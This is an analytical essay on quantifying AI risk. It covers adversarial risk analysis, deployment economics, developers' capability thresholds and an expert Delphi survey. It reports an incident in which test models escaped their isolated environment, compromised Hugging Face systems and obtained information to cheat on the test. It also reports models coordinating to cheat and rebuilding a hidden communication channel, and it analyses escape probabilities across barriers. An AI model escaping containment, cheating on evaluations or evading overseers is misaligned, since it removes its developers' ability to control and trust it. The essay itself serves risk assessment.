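### Predicting the attacker's choice

Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox were answering, defended the product, calling expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether the hazard is terrorism or natural. They have a point, since an analyst who knew about the port's new defences could set the threat to the station at 1 and get the correct loss of $40 million. But she would first have to work out the attacker's response to every possible defence, and multiplying the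 factors doesn't help with that. Small invented examples also show only that the product can mislead, not how often it does so in practice.

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, includes the attacker's choice in the calculation. Bier (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, studied a defender who doesn't know the attacker's preferences and an attacker who can see the defences. In this model, protecting one location makes attacks on the others more likely. In a related model, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) found that the defender sometimes does best to leave a location undefended, and may even turn down a free improvement in its security. For example, guarding an empty monument could lead an attacker to bomb a crowded station instead.

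Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that game theory usually assumes each side knows the other's beliefs and can reason perfectly. They add that game theory tends to recommend expensive defences because it assumes the opponent will do the most damage possible. They prefer adversarial risk analysis, which takes one side's point of view. The analyst assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims, resources and way of thinking, simulates his decision many times, and counts how often he chooses each attack.

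In the port example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the group cares only about the port, perhaps for symbolic reasons, and a 70% chance that it maximises damage. Defending only the port then leaves an expected loss of 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 40 = $35.5 million, which is still worse than the $33.3 million from splitting the money. Defending only the port becomes better once the chance that the group cares only about the port exceeds about 44%.

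The result therefore depends on a guess about how the attacker thinks. Banks and colleagues say that the probabilities of the attacker's actions are the hardest part to obtain. Without a good basis for them, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means splitting the money. That seems reasonable for two targets, but it accounts only for attacks the defender has thought of.

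### The same AI for attackers and defenders

Cybercrime has the same structure. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) models it as a sequence in which a company installs its controls, an attacker observes them and chooses an attack, and the company recovers if the attack succeeds. AI can affect every stage of this sequence.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $100,000, for a total of $10 million. These invented figures show what a new AI model might do:

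| What changes | Attempts | Success rate | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10% | $10 million |
| Criminals become more skilled | 1,000 | 20% | $20 million |
| The higher success rate also attracts newcomers | 1,500 | 20% | $30 million |
| Companies then use the model to fix their software | 1,500 | 8% | $12 million |
| The newcomers give up | 1,000 | 8% | $8 million |

The model's capability is the same in the last four rows. An analyst who plots harm against capability could find that a better model triples the harm or reduces it by a fifth, depending on when she collects the data. The earlier cyber calculation subtracted a fixed percentage for defensive AI, so it leaves out this change over time.

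*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives some evidence that defenders benefit. In a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. The competition doesn't show how quickly the software's users would install patches, and the delay in installing them determines how long the situation in the third row lasts.

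Attackers can also switch between AI models. If one developer's model gives criminals a 20% success rate and the best unfiltered alternative gives them 15%, a perfect filter on the first model reduces their success by 5 percentage points, not 20. The filter's benefit falls further when somebody releases a better unfiltered alternative.

### When better AI reduces deployment

Companies also respond to capability by deciding how widely to use a model and what to let it do. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, presents an economic model in which a company may use AI less when the AI improves. The company chooses its level of deployment, α, and its spending on security, d, to maximise

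profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability and μ is how well the company is organised to use it. The first term is the benefit of deployment, and the second is the growing cost of fitting AI into more of the business. The fraction in square brackets is the probability of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The damage from a breach is λαθ, where λ measures how poorly the company contains it. The last term is the cost of security.

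When λθ is at least 1, the best level of deployment is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Higher capability raises the benefit of each unit of deployment, but it also raises the cost of breaches and security. If λ is above 1, the second effect is larger until θ reaches λ. The table applies Choi's formulas with μ = 2 and λ = 2:

| Capability (θ) | Deployment with no cyber risk | Best deployment | Chance of a breach | Expected breach damage |
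|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 100% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.17 | 71% | 1.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.34 | 35% | 3.80 |
| 8 | 10 | 3.00 | 25% | 12.00 |

(The 100% means that the company leaves the additional risk from AI completely undefended, because security would cost more than it saves. It doesn't mean that the whole company is certain to suffer a breach.)

As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the company cuts deployment by a third and strengthens security, so breach damage rises only from 1.5 to 2. An analyst who held deployment and security at their original levels would overestimate the damage, expecting it to quadruple with capability and reach 6. If the analyst then held both at their new levels while capability quadrupled again, from 2 to 8, they would predict damage of 8. This is an underestimate, because the company triples its deployment and the damage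 reaches 12.

Better containment can have the same effect as the levee. At θ = 2, halving λ makes each unit of deployment half as damaging in a breach, but the company then more than doubles its deployment, and expected breach damage rises from 2.0 to about 3.1. The company is better off because the additional use is worth more than the additional damage, but its customers may not be if they bear some of that damage.

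The fall in deployment depends mainly on the assumption that the company gives more capable AI more authority, such as access to more data and permission to take more actions. If authority stayed fixed, breach damage would not depend on θ, and better AI would always increase deployment. Choi calls the assumption a condition for applying the model, not an established fact. He cites a survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. He acknowledges, however, that such surveys don't show whether privileges grow with capability.

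The fall also requires poor containment (λ above 1) and a company that understands the danger well enough to respond. A company that underestimated λ would deploy more than the formula recommends. Choi treats λ as fixed in the short term because companies need years to rebuild their access controls. The model's units don't correspond to any measured scale of capability or damage, so it is best read as a proof that harm need not follow capability in a simple way.

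### Exposure that depends on capability

In Choi's model, people decide how much authority the AI gets, but an AI system that its operators can't fully control may also obtain access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had got out of their supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that, according to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

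Anyone who multiplied hazard by exposure beforehand would have set the number of outside systems within reach to zero. The product would then have been zero for every model, however capable. A better formula would be

exposure = systems inside the test + q × systems outside

where q is the probability that a model gets out. It depends on how often the model tries and how often an attempt succeeds, so it involves both propensity and capability. Suppose 10,000 outside systems are within reach of a model that gets out. If q is one in a million, the expected number of exposed outside systems is 0.01. If q is 1%, it is 100. The network is the same in both cases, and so are the model's official permissions.

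Tests in which weaker models stayed contained would not have revealed this dependence, because a weak model can fail to escape even when the isolation is flawed. The incident shows that q was above zero for these models in this environment. Estimating how q rises with capability would require knowing how many comparable tests took place, how often models tried to escape, and how often they failed.

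### A record that expires

Engineers can update a loss curve when its inputs change slowly. A river's flood record gradually becomes less reliable as people build on the land around it and the climate warms. AI models change much faster. CSIS cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, task length grows eightfold over a single year of data.

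Suppose a company has 12 AI incidents in a year and replaces its model every three months, with three incidents under each version. Pooling the year's incidents gives a 95% interval for the annual rate of about 6 to 21, but that rate averages over four models, three of which the company no longer uses. Using only the latest model's three incidents gives an interval of about 2 to 35 per year, which is much wider but describes the model now in use.

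A good model of how capability affects incidents would let the company use all 12, but it would have to remain valid while users found new tasks, attackers adapted and the company changed the agent's permissions. CSIS recommends reassessing systems after material changes in their performance, which helps keep estimates of the hazard current. But reassessment can't supply incident data for a newly deployed AI model.

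### Catastrophes without precedent

For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no outcomes to fit at any level of capability. Ten uneventful years are compatible with very different risks:

| Annual risk | Chance of ten uneventful years | Chance of catastrophe in the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 100% | 0% |
| Always 5% | 60% | 19% |
| Starts at 0.01% and doubles every year | 90% | 92% |

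The record supports the first row only slightly more than the third, although the first implies complete safety and the third near-certain disaster. These curves are invented, and nobody has shown that AI risk doubles every year. But we can't distinguish between them by counting past catastrophes more carefully, because there have been none.

A river may have only 50 to 100 years of measurements, but researchers can sometimes extend the record using traces in the landscape that show how high much older floods reached. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The National Research Council found a similar problem with unprecedented kinds of terrorist attack. Asking experts to imagine them produces long lists of speculative threats, and the resulting uncertainty can disrupt planning. FEMA responded by cutting the weight of threat in some grant formulas from 20% to 10%, which makes the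 rankings less sensitive to wrong guesses about attackers but doesn't improve the guesses.

Researchers can still measure some things without a precedent, because a catastrophe usually requires several steps and they can observe the early ones. CSIS describes the steps as rungs on a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which a particular actor could cause a particular harm. Researchers can ask which steps the actor can already complete, which ones AI makes possible, and which are still missing. In one study, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus when they used AI. But the laboratory trial of novices found no significant effect on completing the main physical tasks, so progress on one step didn't establish progress on the next.

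Near misses can provide similar evidence. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had already coordinated to cheat before the Hugging Face incident, without instructions to conduct cyber operations. After OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, agents recreated their communication channel within days. OpenAI could have learned from those events that isolation was weaker than it assumed.

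Near misses are less informative about the final barrier than about earlier ones. Suppose a system has three barriers, and in 1,000 tests a model gets past the first barrier 40 times, the second twice and the third never. From the lack of complete successes alone, we can limit the chance of passing all three to about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). From the intermediate counts, we can estimate that the model passes the first barrier 4% of the time and then the second 5% of the time. But it reached the third barrier only twice, and failing both times is compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.16%, so the intermediate counts lower the limit only by about half, even if we treat the first two rates as exact.

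A better test would start the model just beyond the second barrier. If it never passed the third in 300 such tests, the limit for that barrier would be about 1%, and the combined limit would fall to roughly 0.002%. This assumes that a model placed beyond the second barrier behaves like one that got there by itself, and that recognising the test doesn't change its behaviour. Neither assumption is certain. The first could be wrong if the rare attempts that pass two barriers come from unusually capable or persistent agents.

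Developers also respond to near misses by repairing the barriers. Models may then find other routes, so developers need to measure the rates again after each repair. A fall in recorded near misses may mean that the models have become safer or that the developer has become worse at noticing near misses.

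## Setting limits without a known risk function

Developers must decide whether to release a model without a measured risk function. Most have chosen a level of capability in advance and promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* calls these levels capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's 2025 count, which found such thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies.

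### A step in the safeguards

A single capability threshold is a step function. If C is the model's score and T is the threshold, then

added safeguards = none if C < T, full if C ≥ T

Safeguards increase abruptly at the threshold T, but the harm they are meant to prevent may rise smoothly. In an invented example, a model that scores 50 would do $500 million of harm a year without safeguards. The developer sets T at 50, and its safeguards prevent 90% of the harm. The table shows the remaining harm in two cases, one where harm without safeguards is proportional to the score and one where it doubles every 10 points.

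| Score | Safeguards | Remaining harm, proportional | Remaining harm, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | $400 million | $250 million |
| 49 | None | $490 million | $467 million |
| 50 | Full | $50 million | $50 million |
| 80 | Full | $80 million | $400 million |
| 90 | Full | $90 million | $800 million |

On either curve, a model just below the threshold, without safeguards, does more than nine times as much harm as one just above it with them. If harm is proportional to the score, the same safeguards are enough well past a score of 50. On the doubling curve, a model that scores 90 does more harm with safeguards than one that scores 49 does without them, so the developer needs a second threshold with stronger protections. A developer who doesn't know the curve can't tell how far apart to set the two thresholds.

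Thresholds are still useful because release decisions need a clear answer. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) says that a capability threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, should correspond closely to a specific threat, and should be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. In the paper's example, an official worries that software developers at a power plant or similar site might attack it from inside. One possible threshold is the ability to write malicious code and spread it through the site's network without standard security software detecting it. Before the test, people can debate whether that is the right threshold, instead of arguing about the result afterwards.

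### What the developers' wording presumes

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and that a Critical model could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". In a risk function that adds up the harm from separate pathways, a High model increases an existing term and a Critical model adds a new one. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that High models need safeguards before deployment and Critical models need them during development. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

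Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", and version 3.1 (April 2026) added a lower tier. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, models in that tier receive proportionate assessment and safeguards before they reach a critical level.

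The table paraphrases the biological thresholds from Anthropic's policy and the cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues reproduce. Google DeepMind's entry comes from version 3.0, published in September 2025.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Relation to harm it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | A bottleneck holds harm down until AI removes it |
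| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | A new source of harm appears, of unstated size |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Someone can calculate the harm with and without AI |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Harm rises with the number of people who are able to attack |
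| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the rare specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier | Harm stays low while expertise is scarce |

Google DeepMind's threshold describes an outcome and OpenAI's describes an ability, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's, as Anterola and colleagues point out. They also found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, had no cyber threshold. An earlier version had listed the category but postponed defining it.

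Limits defined by a model's abilities are easier to test, but they still leave room for judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its Astra model. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and its policy instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety.

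Anthropic addresses functional form in its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably in part because of automation. Anthropic explains in a footnote that doubling the speed of progress isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

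Anthropic also argues that the overall risk depends on every developer's models, so a company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe. Attackers can indeed switch to another developer's model, but the argument is convenient for a company that would rather not pause. Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI judges it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

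### From tolerable harm to a score

A risk threshold limits harm, for example to a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 50 people. To turn it into a capability threshold, an analyst needs a risk function to find the capability score at which harm reaches the limit. In the invented example, a developer who would tolerate $300 million of harm a year should set the threshold at 30 if harm is proportional to the score, and at about 43 if harm doubles every 10 points.

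Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in 2024 that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions about a model. Anterola and colleagues follow this proposal, and Gekker and colleagues endorse it. This seems right, since a disputed estimate of harm is a poor basis for a decision that has to be made within days. But the estimate still affects the capability threshold, so an error in the risk function also makes the threshold wrong.

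Companies rarely state how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores reflect written policies rather than practice, and several companies have revised their policies since. Google DeepMind (2025), for instance, says that its assessments include explicit judgments about whether a risk is acceptable.

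As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds specify severity, but not how probable such an outcome may become before a developer has to act. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation of the developer's own framework, so a vague framework leaves a developer with fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

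Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to model systemic risks, which means working out the steps by which an AI model could lead to large-scale harm. A risk model of this kind can describe the route to harm without giving a tested formula for the size of that harm.

### Asking 272 experts

When nobody can measure a probability, one option is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

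The survey covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this once for a future in which organisations and governments add no new AI safeguards, and once for a future with "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

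| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks without new safeguards, and still at least 5% for all 24 with them.

The reliability of these percentages depends first on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk instead of forecasters with proven records, and they acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes. Volunteers for such a survey may also be more worried than other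 experts. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 took part.

The response scale could also have raised the estimates. An expert with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might put 20 on each, and so report a 20% chance of catastrophe. This could help explain why even exposure to toxic content got at least 5%. It can't explain the whole pattern, because experts gave some risks much higher chances than others.

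Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic safeguards short partly to avoid it, though this left experts free to imagine different policies. But in later rounds the experts saw the group's answers, and their own previous answers were already filled in. Agreement after three rounds may therefore mean that the experts learned from one another's reasons, or only that they moved towards the average or kept their old answers.

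An average can also hide disagreement. If half of a panel says 1% and the other half says 41%, the average is 21%, although nobody on the panel believes that figure. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply on the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks without precedents. The study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. The interval would narrow if more experts took part, even if they all shared the same mistake.

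Experts may disagree partly because they interpret the definition differently. Cybercrime added by AI, at the earlier estimate of $67.9 billion a year, would cause more than $100 billion in losses in under two years. An expert who believed that estimate and counted accumulated losses would call a catastrophe almost certain, while one who imagined a single disaster could reasonably say 2%. The scale also omits financial losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" starts. If we treat its death and financial limits for catastrophe as equivalent, a death counts for about $100,000. The limits in the California and New York laws imply about $20 million per death or serious injury, 200 times as much. Saeri and colleagues accept that their limits for different kinds of harm may not match.

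The study is better evidence of which risks worry specialists than of how probable a catastrophe is. Even their ranking of those risks depends on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, but twentieth by average severity.

### Bounds that don't need the whole curve

An analyst can sometimes put bounds on a risk without knowing the function's form, for example by assuming that a more capable model never does less harm if attackers, users and defences stay the same (monotonicity). Suppose novices in trials succeed at a dangerous task 2% of the time with a model that scores 40 on a capability test, and 10% of the time with one that scores 80. Under this assumption, the rate for a model that scores 60 must be between 2% and 10%, apart from sampling error.

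For a model that scores 100, the same assumption implies only that the rate is between 10% and 100%. Monotonicity is therefore most useful to a developer whose model is weaker than others that researchers have already studied, because it gives a frontier developer only a minimum rate. The assumption can also fail for total harm, because companies may improve their defences as models improve.

Other bounds deal with dependence. For two events with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one happens can't be lower than the larger of the two, or higher than a + b (or 100%, if that is smaller). Together with the limits given earlier for both events happening, these are called Fréchet bounds. Here they are for the Delphi study's top two risks, at 21.5% and 21.0%:

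| How the two catastrophes are related | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 0% | 42.5% |
| They are independent | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| They coincide as often as possible | 21.0% | 21.5% |

The truth is probably closer to the last row than it would be if the two categories were independent, because they overlap. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon could count as both.

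Bounds like these can be enough for a decision. With pragmatic safeguards, each of the two risks has a 12% chance of occurring, so the chance of at least one is between 12% and 24%. Saeri and colleagues say that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. A regulator who accepted the experts' estimates and that limit could judge the combined risk intolerable without knowing how the two risks are related.

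The bounds are much less useful for the 18 risks with estimates of at least 10%, whose probabilities add up to more than 100%. If each of the 18 had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against such conclusions because they didn't ask about joint probabilities and catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

Sensitivity analysis over several forms is more demanding. The analyst lists the plausible functions and looks for a decision that is acceptable under all of them. Take the three functions from the start, which all gave 100 people harmed at intensity 10 with 1,000 people exposed. Suppose the intensity is about to rise to 15, and a developer wants to limit exposure so that no more than 100 people come to harm:

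| Function | Share harmed at intensity 15 | Most people who can be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 15% | 666 |
| Threshold | 35% | 285 |
| Saturating | 10.3% | 969 |

A limit of 285 people works for every function in the table. If the developer relied on the product of hazard and exposure and allowed 666, about 233 people would come to harm under the threshold function. But under the saturating function, the limit of 285 would exclude 684 people unnecessarily. The lower limit also protects people only if the true function is in the table or is no worse than those that are.

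### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of quantification argue that people already make assumptions about harm when they set a threshold, and that numbers let others see and challenge them. For example, Anterola and colleagues published every input to the earlier cyber estimate, so readers can change one assumption at a time and find that the $68 billion could be $33 billion or $164 billion. They couldn't do this with a threshold defined only as "severe" harm. A common unit also lets readers compare companies whose thresholds are worded differently.

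Critics reply that a number can seem more certain than the evidence behind it. The estimate of $67.9 billion has three significant figures, although the low and high ends of its baseline differ by a factor of ten. Caveats also tend to disappear when people repeat a number. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. But the headline on the study's own summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

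Khlaaf (2023) raises a deeper objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Engineers assess a system for stated operating conditions, which they call its operational design domain. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design. General-purpose models have no such domain, and Khlaaf argues that their risk is intractable to evaluate because they have too many possible uses. She recommends a separate assessment for each intended use, covering the people involved, the ways into the system and the assets at stake.

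She doesn't object to numbers as such. Her own method multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity, and in one example she gives a likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in 10. She leaves how to determine such likelihoods to future research.

Her argument is persuasive for a hospital or a bank, which can decide what its system is for and who may use it. It is less useful for deliberate misuse, because a criminal won't stay within the intended domain. The cyber models define the attack instead of the application, which gives them a context of a kind. Her objection still holds for an estimate of the total risk from everything a general-purpose model might do, because that estimate has no context.

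*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports a middle position from a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It recommends sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. Where risks are measurable, analysts should estimate probability and severity. Cybersecurity is the best candidate for this, because it has incident reports and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. Where the margins of error would be too wide, analysts should describe representative scenarios and base the tiers on how much of each scenario has come true. They should base tiers on capability alone only where scenarios don't work either.

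This order of preference is sensible, but it doesn't specify how wide a margin of error is too wide. Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers, so that a system close to a higher tier doesn't end up in a lower one by mistake. The buffer should be larger when measurements are less precise or the possible harm is more severe.

Suppose the limit for a tier is a 50% success rate on a cyber range. If a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, its true rate could be as high as 56%, so a cautious developer would put it in the higher tier. If it succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts, its true rate could be no higher than about 29%, and the developer could safely use the lower tier.

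Anterola and colleagues' trigger is any complete attack on The Last Ones. It uses the other end of the interval, formally requiring a lower confidence limit above zero, which a single success always gives. Under this rule, a model that failed all ten attempts would need no extra safeguards, although its true success rate could be as high as 31%.
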